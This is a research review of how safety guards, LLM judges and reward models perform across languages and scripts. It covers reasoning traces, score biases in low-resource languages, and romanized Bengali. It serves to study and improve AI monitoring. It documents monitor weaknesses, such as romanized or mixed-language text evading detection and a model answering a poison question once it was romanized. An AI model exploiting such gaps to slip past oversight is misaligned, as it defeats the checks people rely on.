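Some guards do no worse on reasoning traces than on answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a hand-labelled set of English traces that reasoning models wrote for prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 scored 72.0 on these traces and 67.9 on BeaverTails answers, while WildGuard scored 71.4 on the traces and 84.4 on the answers. The two sets may differ in their share of unsafe items, but that could not raise one guard's score and lower the other's by so much, so the difficulty of traces evidently depends on the guard.

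### Harm sentence by sentence

A single label for a whole trace doesn't show how mixed its content is. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces from the ReasoningShield training data and gave each of their 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels for what the sentence does, such as supplying harmful technical details, overriding a reason to refuse, or suggesting a safer alternative. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used examples from these to label the full set. Even in these traces, 31% of the sentences were neutral or favoured safety.

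Detectors separated harmful sentences from the rest fairly well but did poorly at telling the 16 kinds apart. Among methods that use a model's internal activations, a simple classifier called a linear probe did best. Its macro F1, a score that gives each label equal weight, was above 85 on the two-way distinction and between 46 and 50 on all 16 labels. Among general models that take text as input, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the 16 labels, with 56. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 64 after training on the labelled sentences.

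Choosing among 16 labels instead of two would lower scores anyway, and some of the labels are rare. The detectors also classified each sentence separately, although its role may depend on what follows. For example, "This activity is illegal" acknowledges a risk if a refusal comes next, but is an empty disclaimer if harmful instructions follow. A monitor has to follow the reasoning across sentences to distinguish these cases, which is presumably harder in a language it processes less well.

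In 70% of the traces that reached harmful planning or instructions, none of the five sentences before that point expressed caution or argued for complying. A monitor that looks for a model arguing itself out of refusing would often have nothing to detect.

Guards also have trouble pointing to the harmful content. Wu and colleagues compared some guards' explanations of their decisions with the quoted evidence in TRACE. Even YuFeng-XGuard-8B's explanations scored only 14.88 out of 100 for word overlap on traces. This measure is rather strict, because an explanation in the guard's own words may be right and still share few words with the quotation.

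Li and colleagues leave other languages for future work, and HarmThoughts relies on their traces, so neither dataset shows whether these difficulties grow outside English. In the closest experiment, the researchers disguised 100 harmful traces in five ways, including mixing languages, and Llama Guard 4 caught only a third of the 500 disguised versions. They report the five disguises together, so the effect of mixing languages alone is unknown.

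### What could raise the Chinese scores

The table gives F1 for six of the 18 guards in TRACE. ShieldGemma comes from Google, and PolyGuard from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2.

| Guard | Prompts, English | Prompts, Chinese | Traces, English | Traces, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 59.43 | 64.49 | 56.13 | 69.54 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 87.30 | 92.32 | 73.77 | 81.13 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 87.49 | 91.03 | 82.82 | 88.46 |
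| WildGuard | 86.29 | 86.67 | 58.95 | 61.57 |
| PolyGuard-0.5B | 82.65 | 86.63 | 65.65 | 66.89 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69.13 | 57.40 | 50.48 | 51.48 |

On average, the 18 guards scored about 6 points higher on Chinese traces than on English ones. Llama Guard 4 gained the least, and it was the only guard to do worse in Chinese on prompts and on answers. Because nearly all the guards did better in Chinese despite coming from many developers, the cause may well be the test rather than the guards.

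An obvious candidate is the share of unsafe items. Wu and colleagues don't report it by language, but their results for one type of attack offer a clue. On prompts disguised with ciphers, the two sizes of ShieldGemma have identical scores in both languages, on prompts, traces and answers alike. This is what one would see if both guards flagged everything. The F1 of such a guard, as a fraction, is

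F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of unsafe items. ShieldGemma's scores of 53.50 on English traces and 69.57 on Chinese ones would then mean that 37% of the English traces and 53% of the Chinese traces were unsafe.

If the whole dataset had this imbalance and YuFeng-XGuard-8B made errors at its overall rates in both languages, it would score 81 in English and 86 in Chinese. That is a gap of 5.5 points, compared with the actual gap of 5.6. The cipher prompts are a small and unusual part of the data, with perhaps only 30 Chinese triples, so the imbalance elsewhere could be quite different. Still, a guard that reads both languages equally well could easily produce scores like the published ones.

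Separate error rates for English and Chinese would settle this and show whether the guards missed less harm in Chinese or raised fewer false alarms. But Wu and colleagues report false positive and false negative rates only for the two languages combined.

The language of the traces is also uncertain, because the researchers group them by prompt language and do not state which language the models reasoned in. The two Qwen3 models probably wrote Chinese traces, since they reason in English by default except on Chinese prompts. If the two Gemma models reasoned in English, some of the "Chinese" scores are for English traces.

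The sampling and labelling may also have favoured Chinese. The Chinese requests may be easier to judge, and the 2,972 missing triples may have come disproportionately from one language. All three labelling models come from Chinese developers and may label Chinese text more accurately. That would raise the Chinese scores, because a guard's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. The human check doesn't rule this out, since its kappa covers both languages together. Similar labelling tendencies in these models and Alibaba's own guards are a less convincing explanation, as Google's ShieldGemma-9B gained the most.

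### The same guards on translated text

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a fairer comparison, though on answers instead of traces. It reports F1 for several of the same guards on English test sets and their Chinese translations, so the share of unsafe items is the same in both languages if the translated items keep their labels. In the next table, the first two score columns are for answers in TRACE and the last two are for answers in WildGuardTest, a safety test set from Ai2. Qwen3Guard is in strict mode on WildGuardTest.

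| Guard | TRACE, English | TRACE, Chinese | WildGuardTest, English | WildGuardTest, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 55.1 | 68.2 | 49.9 | 42.8 |
| WildGuard | 68.1 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.1 | 88.0 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 64.7 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.0 | 59.9 | 66.4 | 54.1 |

All five guards did worse in Chinese on the translated answers. ShieldGemma-9B scored 7 points lower in Chinese on these answers but 13 points higher in TRACE, so the TRACE result is poor evidence that it handles Chinese better than English. Alibaba produced the Chinese versions with its own translation model, so translation errors may explain some of the losses. Llama Guard 4 did worse in Chinese on both sets of answers, which suggests that the guard itself is weaker in Chinese.

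Qwen3Guard-8B lost only about a point. Its training data is 27% Chinese and 22% English, so a guard trained on enough Chinese can apparently process the script with little difficulty. Together, the two tests suggest that a non-Latin script doesn't necessarily do serious harm, though neither rules out a modest penalty for Chinese in other guards. Because Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages, the tests can't show what happens when a guard is trained on little text in a non-Latin script.

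## How automated judges score the same text in 23 languages

The English and Chinese traces in TRACE had different content, so the test set may have caused the gap between their scores. Parallel text removes most of that uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues had four LLM judges and four reward models score the same answers in 23 languages. Answers in languages with less training text tended to get higher scores, so a filter built on these evaluators would let more bad answers through in those languages. The evaluators read prompts and finished answers, not reasoning traces.

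### The answers and the evaluators

The answers come from RewardBench, an English dataset for testing reward models, and M-RewardBench, its translation into 22 other languages. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The four categories are ordinary chat, harder chat questions designed to mislead the evaluator, safety, and reasoning. In the safety category, the worse answer often helps with a harmful request.

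Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answers, about 100 per category in each language, because these received a wider range of scores. High scores for these answers are a direct concern because a filter should stop them. But the results don't show whether good answers also score higher in the same languages.

They describe the translations as the work of professionals, but *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that Google Translate produced them. The researchers had people evaluate the output and removed items with several errors or with ideas specific to English. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then agreed with the original preferences 94% to 98% of the time. The labels are therefore mostly sound, but awkward or wrong translations could still explain some of the differences in scores.

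The judges are Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya Expanse 32B and M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained specifically for multilingual evaluation. They graded each answer from 1 to 5, following instructions in the language of the answer, so differences in how a judge processed the instructions across languages may also have affected its scores. The reward models receive no instructions, which makes their results easier to interpret. Two are based on Llama 3.1 (URM-Llama and Skywork-Llama), one on Qwen2 (BTRM-Qwen) and one on Gemma 2 (Skywork-Gemma).

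### Resource level and script

The table gives average scores over all four categories for some of the languages. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers standardized their scores to make zero the average across languages.

| Language | Script | Judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 3.46 | −0.14 |
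| Hebrew | Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Romanian | Latin | 3.32 | 0.17 |
| Indonesian | Latin | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | Latin | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | Latin | 3.23 | −0.30 |

Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl. Reward models tended to give higher scores to text in languages with smaller shares. Spearman's rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that scores always rose as the share fell, and the ordinary linear correlation was −0.58. The judges showed the same tendency less strongly.

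Resource level fits the reward models' scores better than script does. Chinese and Japanese have their own scripts but plenty of web text, and both score below average. Romanian uses the Latin alphabet, has less web text, and scores above average. Indonesian is an exception, scoring as low as Chinese despite having less text. The judges' scores are harder to interpret, because they give Japanese and Korean higher scores than any Western European language. Script may affect their scores more, or they may process the instructions differently in those languages.

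A language's share of the web is also only a rough guide to what a particular model has learned. BTRM-Qwen, whose base model comes from a Chinese company, scored Chinese lowest in three of the four categories, while Skywork-Llama scored English lowest in all four. Each seems strictest in the language it probably knows best. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found a related pattern in reward models' consistency. A Qwen-based model was most consistent in Chinese, while models based on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The paper suggests that the mix of languages in the training data is the reason.

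All 23 languages have at least a moderate amount of text. They don't include Swahili, Telugu or Yoruba, the languages in which models reasoned worst, so extending the trend to those three would be risky.

The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators, but the pattern varied by evaluator. The average scores for each language had a correlation of 0.59 between the two Llama-based reward models, but near zero between some pairs from different model families. The evaluators agreed mostly on which languages scored highest and lowest.

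### A correct ranking with an uneven threshold

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better of two answers higher. This check can't detect a shift that affects a whole language, because adding a constant *b* to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But a filter compares each score with a fixed threshold *T*, and

s + b ≥ T is the same as s ≥ T − b.

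Adding *b* to every score therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by *b* for that language alone.

One item asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the question's assumption, and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-Llama ranks them correctly in both English and Ukrainian. However, it scores the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same threshold rejects the English version and accepts the Ukrainian one.

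The same thing happens across the safety category. Skywork-Llama ranks the better answer higher in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs, but it accepts 23% of the worse answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. If scores in both languages followed bell curves of equal width, a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations would produce this difference in acceptance rates.

The acceptance gap is the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates of any language. Averaged over the four reward models, it was 43.0 percentage points on the harder chat questions and 36.9 on safety. The Ukrainian example exceeds 43 points because it concerns a single model. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the median, so half of all answers pass. Many scores lie close to the median, so a shift in scores there changes many decisions. A stricter filter would probably show a smaller gap in percentage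 points, though the ratio between the two rates could be larger. Some of the gap is noise, because each rate is based on 100 answers or fewer and the gap is measured between the two most extreme of 23 languages.

Pairwise accuracy can fall sharply outside English. On ordinary chat, Skywork-Llama's accuracy falls from 99% in English to 74% in Hebrew, and URM-Llama's from 97% to 56%, barely better than guessing. The high scores could therefore have another explanation. An evaluator that can't tell good answers from bad ones in Hebrew may give both a middling score, which raises the scores of bad answers and lowers those of good ones. Scoring the better answers as well would distinguish this from general leniency, which would raise their scores too. Raising the threshold corrects leniency, but it makes an evaluator that can't tell the answers apart reject good ones.

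### Newer judges

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on the safety and harder chat items with two judges they call frontier models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Both again gave higher grades to languages with less web text, with rank correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. On safety, the acceptance gap was 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B. Writing out its reasoning before grading did not remove Qwen3-32B's bias. But Qwen3-32B is smaller than two of the judges in the main experiment, and both new judges date from 2025, so the test provides little evidence about whether the bias shrinks in the strongest models.

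*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) tested judges including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Six judges, prompted in eight languages, scored software that AI agents had written for 55 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored the software 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did when the prompts were in English, but 11 points lower when they were in Spanish.

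To isolate such peculiarities, the researchers take a judge's average score in a language, subtract the judge's average over all languages and the language's average over all judges, and add the overall average. The result measures how far the judge departs from the others in that language. GPT-4o scored 12 points high in English and 21 points low in Spanish. GPT-5.4 scored 7 points low in English and 8 points high in Swahili, but both GPT-5.4 figures are within the margin of error of about 10 points.

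This calculation removes any shift that all the judges share, such as general leniency towards languages with little text, so it can't confirm or refute that finding for newer models. It shows that a judge may have a large bias of its own on top of any shared one, so a correction for one judge may be wrong for another.

### What uncertainty explains

Models generally do worse in languages with less training text, so it may seem odd that they score those languages higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model that is unsure what good text looks like in a language holds it to a looser standard. To test this, they treat the score of an answer in a given language as a sum of four parts:

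score = content + β × surprise + language baseline + noise.

Content is the score the answer would get if language made no difference. Surprise measures how improbable the text is under the model, and β is the change in score for each unit of surprise. The language baseline is any remaining shift in score common to all answers in a given language.

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is close to zero for a likely token and large for an unlikely one. Researchers often average surprise over the tokens of a text, but Zhou and colleagues add it up because tokenizers split less familiar languages into more pieces. Total surprise then rises with the number of tokens, so the average hides the difference between languages. For URM-Llama, total surprise was 9,441 for the average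 Hebrew answer and 3,603 for the average English one, while the averages per token were nearly identical, at 33.97 and 33.52.

If surprise per token is about the same in every language, total surprise is little more than a count of tokens. We then can't tell from a high score whether the model was uncertain or the text just had more tokens.

The values per token are also suspiciously high. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would average 11.8 (or 17 with base-2 logarithms). An average above 33 suggests a fault in the measurement, which would also help explain why the figure hardly varies between languages.

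Uncertainty can also be measured without token probabilities. For two of the judges, the researchers sampled five written judgments of each answer and measured how much their meanings differed. Languages with more disagreement received higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.68 for Qwen2.5 and 0.65 for Llama. For individual answers, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24. Uncertainty therefore seems related to the differences between languages, but it poorly predicts how a judge will score a particular answer.

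The researchers then fitted three regressions to the reward models' scores. One predicts the score from total surprise, another from language, and the third from both. If surprise accounted for the whole language effect, adding language to the surprise regression would not improve its predictions. The table shows how much of the variation in safety scores each regression explains.

| Reward model | Surprise alone | Language alone | Both |
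|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | 1.7% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| URM-Llama | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork-Gemma | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Skywork-Llama | 6.0% | 9.3% | 14.0% |

Adding language improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. The exception was URM-Llama on safety, where language explained almost nothing beyond what surprise already explained. Language added most for Skywork-Llama on the harder chat questions, raising the explained variation from 1.4% to 20.5%.

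The low percentages are compatible with large acceptance gaps. Most of the variation comes from differences between answers, but a modest shift can still move many answers across a threshold. The regressions also omit the content term, although the data would allow it because every answer appears in all 23 languages. Longer answers have more total surprise in any language, so β partly reflects the effect of length within a language.

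To test whether more surprising answers generally score higher, Zhou and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each language. On the harder chat questions, URM-Llama scored more surprising answers significantly lower in all 23 languages, while BTRM-Qwen scored them significantly higher in all 23. On safety, the average relationship between surprise and score was positive for all four reward models, though it was significant in only a few languages for two of them. Because surprising answers don't consistently score higher, the difficulty of individual answers can't fully explain the gap between languages.

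The differences between languages that remain after these controls have no identified cause. The regression records only which language a text is in, so its estimate for Hindi combines the effects of Hindi's script, grammar, share of the training data and translation quality. Separating the effect of script would require comparing the same language in two scripts, such as Bengali in Bengali and Latin letters.

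### Correcting scores language by language

The simplest correction is to measure how far a language's average score lies above or below the overall average and subtract that difference from every score in the language. This is equivalent to giving each language its own threshold. Zhou and colleagues tried it on the four reward models, with these average acceptance gaps in percentage points:

| Category | Before | After |
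|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Harder chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

Across the 16 combinations, the correction reduced the gap by an average of 60.9%. The researchers also report that it removed all variation between the languages' average scores, but subtracting each language's average does this by definition. They appear to have calculated the offsets from the same answers they then corrected, so the improvement on new answers could be smaller.

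Some of the remaining gap arises because scores vary more in some languages than in others. After the correction, their standard deviation is 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If both follow bell curves, a strict filter that accepts only scores at least 10 points above the average would accept about 4.6% of the English answers and 1.7% of the Persian ones, even though the averages are equal. Correcting this would require rescaling the scores as well as shifting them.

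Reward models also score the same answer differently across languages by amounts that vary from answer to answer, so no single offset can correct for them. On average, these differences account for 18.8% of the variation in the corrected scores. For example, a phrase may sound ruder in one translation than in another, or a model may have learned the relevant facts in only one of the languages.

Offsets also require parallel text. If a developer calculated them from ordinary traffic, and users of one language actually received more harmful answers, the correction would remove part of that real difference as if it were bias. To calculate offsets for a trace monitor, a developer would need the same traces in every language, with labels that people had checked.

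The filter must also identify the language of each text to apply the right threshold. Language identification is unreliable on text that mixes languages, and reasoning traces often mix them because many models drift into English when told to reason in another language.

Mahmood and colleagues propose correcting each judge's scores by subtracting how far that judge departs from the rest of the panel. They report that this raised a five-judge panel's agreement with human preferences in M-RewardBench from 68.7% to 76.6%. However, the five judges' corrections add up to zero in each language, so they should leave the panel's average score unchanged. The gain may have come from the test counting ties as disagreement.

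### The direction of the error

All of these evaluators score quality or acceptability, whereas many monitors score suspicion, and it is unclear how the same bias would affect them. If a judge is lenient in Hindi, it will give Hindi traces lower suspicion scores and miss more harm. But if it tends to give higher numbers when it is unsure, whatever the scale measures, Hindi traces will get higher suspicion scores and raise more false alarms. Having one judge rate the same parallel traces for both acceptability and suspicion would distinguish these two biases. Zhou and colleagues asked only for a quality score, even on the safety items.

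An older example shows that suspicion scores can be too high. Perspective API, a Google service that many websites have used to moderate comments, scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. In tests from 2022 and 2023, *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with those of their English translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English, and a moderator relying on the scores would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in English on average.

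German uses the Latin alphabet and has a lot of web text, so neither resource level nor script would have predicted this. German tweets with and without letters such as ä and ü had similar scores. A few exact values made up more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault specific to that system.

*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) studied programs that reward a model during training if its answer exactly matches the correct one. The programs' main error was denying the reward for correct answers, and how often they did this varied between languages.

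Even for quality scores, the evidence conflicts on direction. *Fairness or Fluency?*, by a different team (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with little training text. In its own experiments, seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions. When one answer was in English and the other in another language, most judges favoured the English one. The model's familiarity with the wording explained only part of this preference.

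Some of the conflict may arise because comparing two answers side by side is a different task from scoring one alone. The quality of the answers may also contribute. If judges give middling scores in languages they read poorly, their scores will be too low in studies of good answers and too high in studies of bad ones. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the error for each monitor, on both harmful and harmless traces.

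### Consistency and how often researchers check it

Average scores can match across languages even if a judge gives different verdicts on the same items. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge parallel answers in five tasks, covering 25 languages in total. They measured the consistency of verdicts across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. They report an average of about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with English verdicts was generally higher in European languages and lowest in languages with little training text, such as Telugu.

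These figures make the judges look less consistent than they were, because every answer in the test was correct. On a reading-comprehension task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would match about 95.4% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to an actual match rate of about 96.1%. The test also can't show how often a judge accepts a wrong answer in one language and rejects it in another, which matters more for safety.

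Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, despite its multilingual training. Asking models to explain their grades helped somewhat. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading comprehension and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translation. A majority vote of three models gave more consistent yes-or-no verdicts than the best of the three in only two of the five tasks.

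In 2024, Gureja and colleagues tested 25 models on M-RewardBench and looked for linguistic patterns in the results. Average pairwise accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Accuracy was higher in languages with more data, in Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and in the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families.

These breakdowns can't separate the effect of one property from another, because many of the groups contain a single language. Chinese is the only Sino-Tibetan language in the set, Turkish the only Turkic one, and Hindi the only one in Devanagari. Switching to a better translation system also raised accuracy by one to three points, which is large compared with the six-point gap between the best and worst languages.

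Despite such findings, many researchers use judges in languages where nobody has checked them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that use LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. In two more, they tested only the judge's consistency, and in eight they did not evaluate it at all. Three of those eight papers used judges on languages with little training text, including Nepali and Yoruba.

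The count of 23 is generous because a paper qualifies with a check in only one language. One group of researchers built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a suitable dataset already existed. A trace monitor validated this way could have the wrong threshold in the other four languages without its developers noticing.

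## Bengali in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English

Comparing one language in two scripts keeps the words, grammar and meaning the same, so it gives stronger evidence about the effect of script than comparing Hindi with Spanish or than M-RewardBench's comparison of scripts.

The comparison also matches how people write. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health nonprofit and found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters.

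Changing the script still changes the spelling, because romanized Bengali has no standard form and merges some sounds that the Bengali alphabet keeps apart. Nepali has the same problem. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *pani*, which can mean either "also" or "water", two words spelled differently in Devanagari. Tokenization and the amount of training text also change, so a gap in results between the two scripts reflects all these effects together.

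### Three versions of each prompt

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,245 Bengali prompts from six public sources. Five are safety datasets, mostly translated or adapted from English. The sixth is a set of negative product reviews, which the researchers turned into customer-service requests because the other sources had few safe prompts.

Each prompt has one of four labels. "Offensive" prompts insult or discriminate without asking for harmful help, "harmful" prompts ask for help with something low- or medium-risk, "severe" prompts ask for help with something high-risk, and the rest are "safe". The researchers assigned the labels by rule from the categories in the original datasets, without reviewing each prompt. Some of the rules are questionable. For example, every mental-health prompt from the XSafety dataset counts as harmful, but *BanglaVeilGuard*, which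 also draws on XSafety, gives a question about talking calmly with a negative friend as an example of a safe prompt on a sensitive subject. Rules like this probably make guards seem to miss more harm than they do, but the rules affect all three versions of a prompt equally.

The first version is the original in Bengali script. For the second, a translation model rewrote the prompt in Latin letters with the same words in the same order. For the third, a program replaced about 40% of the words with words from another language. That language was English for 60% of the prompts, Hindi for 25% and Urdu for 15%, each in its own script. The mixed sentences are often ungrammatical. Nobody checked the romanized or mixed versions by hand.

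The test set has 2,049 prompts in all three versions, 1,351 of them unsafe. Because it contains users' prompts rather than reasoning traces, it measures how well guards recognise a harmful request in each form, but not whether they can follow a long chain of reasoning.

### Detection and false alarms

Kabir and colleagues ran three guards on the test in October 2026 and prompted six general language models to label the same text. The table gives the percentages of unsafe and safe prompts that the guards and three of the language models flagged.

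| System | Unsafe, Bengali script | Unsafe, mixed | Unsafe, Latin letters | Safe, Bengali script | Safe, mixed | Safe, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| PolyGuard | 67.3 | 64.8 | 39.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 69.7 | 67.7 | 37.1 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.6 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 45.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
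| Command A+ | 50.6 | 42.0 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Mixing in words from other languages made little difference to most systems, and on average the six language models lost about as much accuracy with Hindi or Urdu words as with English ones. Writing Bengali in Latin letters hurt performance much more. PolyGuard and IndicGuard caught about 30 percentage points less of the unsafe text. Detection of severe prompts, the most dangerous requests, fell from 84% to 56% for PolyGuard and from 84% to 49% for IndicGuard.

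Llama Guard 3 correctly flagged 651 unsafe prompts in Latin letters, up from 577 in Bengali script, but its false alarms rose from 7 to 138, so most of the extra flags were mistakes. A test that reported only detection would have shown an improvement, making Llama Guard 3 look like an exception.

The mistakes would matter even more in ordinary use, where unsafe prompts are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were unsafe and the guard erred at the rates in the table, it would flag 43 unsafe and 99 safe prompts in Bengali script, so about 30% of its flags would be right. In Latin letters it would flag 48 unsafe and 1,960 safe prompts. Only 2.4% of those flags would be right, and anyone reviewing them would soon learn to ignore them.

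The three guards therefore fail in different ways. IndicGuard flagged fewer prompts in Latin letters, both safe and unsafe, which is consistent with a drop in all its scores, so a lower threshold might recover some of the unsafe prompts it missed. PolyGuard caught fewer unsafe prompts and raised more false alarms. A uniform shift in scores can't cause both, so PolyGuard must have become worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Llama Guard flagged more prompts of both kinds, but a uniform upward shift large enough to cause so many false alarms would probably have made it catch many more unsafe prompts than it did.

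The language models varied just as much. On average, the six models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script and 63.4% in Latin letters. Command A+ missed nearly nine in ten, while Gemma 4 did almost equally well in both scripts, so romanization need not cause a large loss. Romanization also affected the models' own answers. GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when the question was in Bengali script, but gave a quantity when the same question was in Latin letters.

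The false alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are customer requests built from a small set of templates. If a guard misreads the romanized wording of one template, it may flag dozens of prompts for the same reason. Customer complaints are also easy to recognise as harmless, so the rates could be higher for safe questions about medicine, crime or religion.

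*BanglaVeilGuard* reports a smaller test of 354 prompts in six forms of Bengali, including misspelled and dialect text. Across all six forms combined, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 55.2% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 13.3% of the safe ones, while a guard from Nvidia caught 41.7% and flagged 35.6%. These totals don't show which form caused the errors, but they are another case of low detection together with many false alarms.

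### What training on each form changes

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier, again called BanglaShield. It has only 237 million parameters and builds on MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages that had already been trained on some romanized text. After training on all three forms of Bengali, BanglaShield misclassified at most 1% of the unsafe prompts as safe in each form.

The template prompts make this result look better than it is. The classifier had seen the same templates in training and labelled all 576 template prompts correctly. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 17 safe prompts in Bengali script and 23 in Latin letters, all among the other 122 safe prompts. Its false alarm rate on those 122 was therefore about 14% in Bengali script and 19% in Latin letters, compared with 2% and 3% on the whole set.

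In a more informative experiment, separate copies of the classifier were each trained on a single form, using the same prompts and labels. The scores below are macro F1 over the four labels, out of 100.

| Trained on | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed text | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
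| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The copy trained on Bengali in Latin letters scored 80.2 on romanized prompts but did badly on Bengali script, and the copy trained on Bengali script had the opposite weakness. This is strong evidence that most of the gap comes from training data rather than from the Latin letters themselves. Training on Bengali script also helped with mixed text, and training on mixed text helped with Bengali script, presumably because the two forms share most of their words and letters. The classifier trained on all three forms still scored 3.4 points lower on Latin letters than on Bengali script, perhaps because romanized spelling loses information or because MuRIL was pretrained on less romanized text.

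The same model produced the romanized prompts for training and testing, so their spelling is probably more consistent than real users' spelling. The classifier might do worse on messages that people type themselves.

Other evidence also suggests that Latin letters are in themselves only a small obstacle. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) compared language models trained from the start on romanized text with models trained on the original scripts. The romanized models' average performance was only 0.5% or 1.3% lower, depending on the romanization method.

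IndicGuard's training fits this explanation. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (*IndicGuard*, 2026) trained it on ten Indian languages, using Google Translate to produce much of the data. The data included about 25,000 Bengali examples, but Kabir and colleagues list no romanized Bengali among them. They list no Bengali at all for PolyGuard, yet it did almost as well as IndicGuard in Bengali script, presumably because its base model had been trained on Bengali script before the safety training. A guard may therefore work without safety examples in a particular form of a language if its base model handles that form well. Romanized Bengali seems to lack both the safety examples and a base model that handles it well.

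Research on the internals of language models suggests why learning a language in one script may not help with the same language in another. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for units in a model's network that respond mainly to one language. Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters activated largely separate sets of these units, and the romanized set had almost nothing in common with the English one. The separation remained in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate romanized text fairly well. But the study selected only language-specific units, so the models might still represent the meaning of both forms in other units.

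### Real messages in Latin letters

Khullar and colleagues tested whether the problem extends to text that people type themselves. They had language models sort 3,153 real messages about pregnancy and newborns into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, though not Bengali. All the models did worse on romanized messages than on those in native script.

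People may write about different things in the two scripts, so the researchers had GPT-4o convert the romanized messages back to native script. This raised GPT-4o's weighted F1, an average of the scores for the three labels, from 75.9 to 80.1, and that of a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters from 70.5 to 78.0. The two models scored 78.5 and 78.2 on messages originally in native script, so conversion closed the gap for GPT-4o and nearly closed it for Qwen3. On 453 health questions translated into both scripts, five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower in Latin letters.

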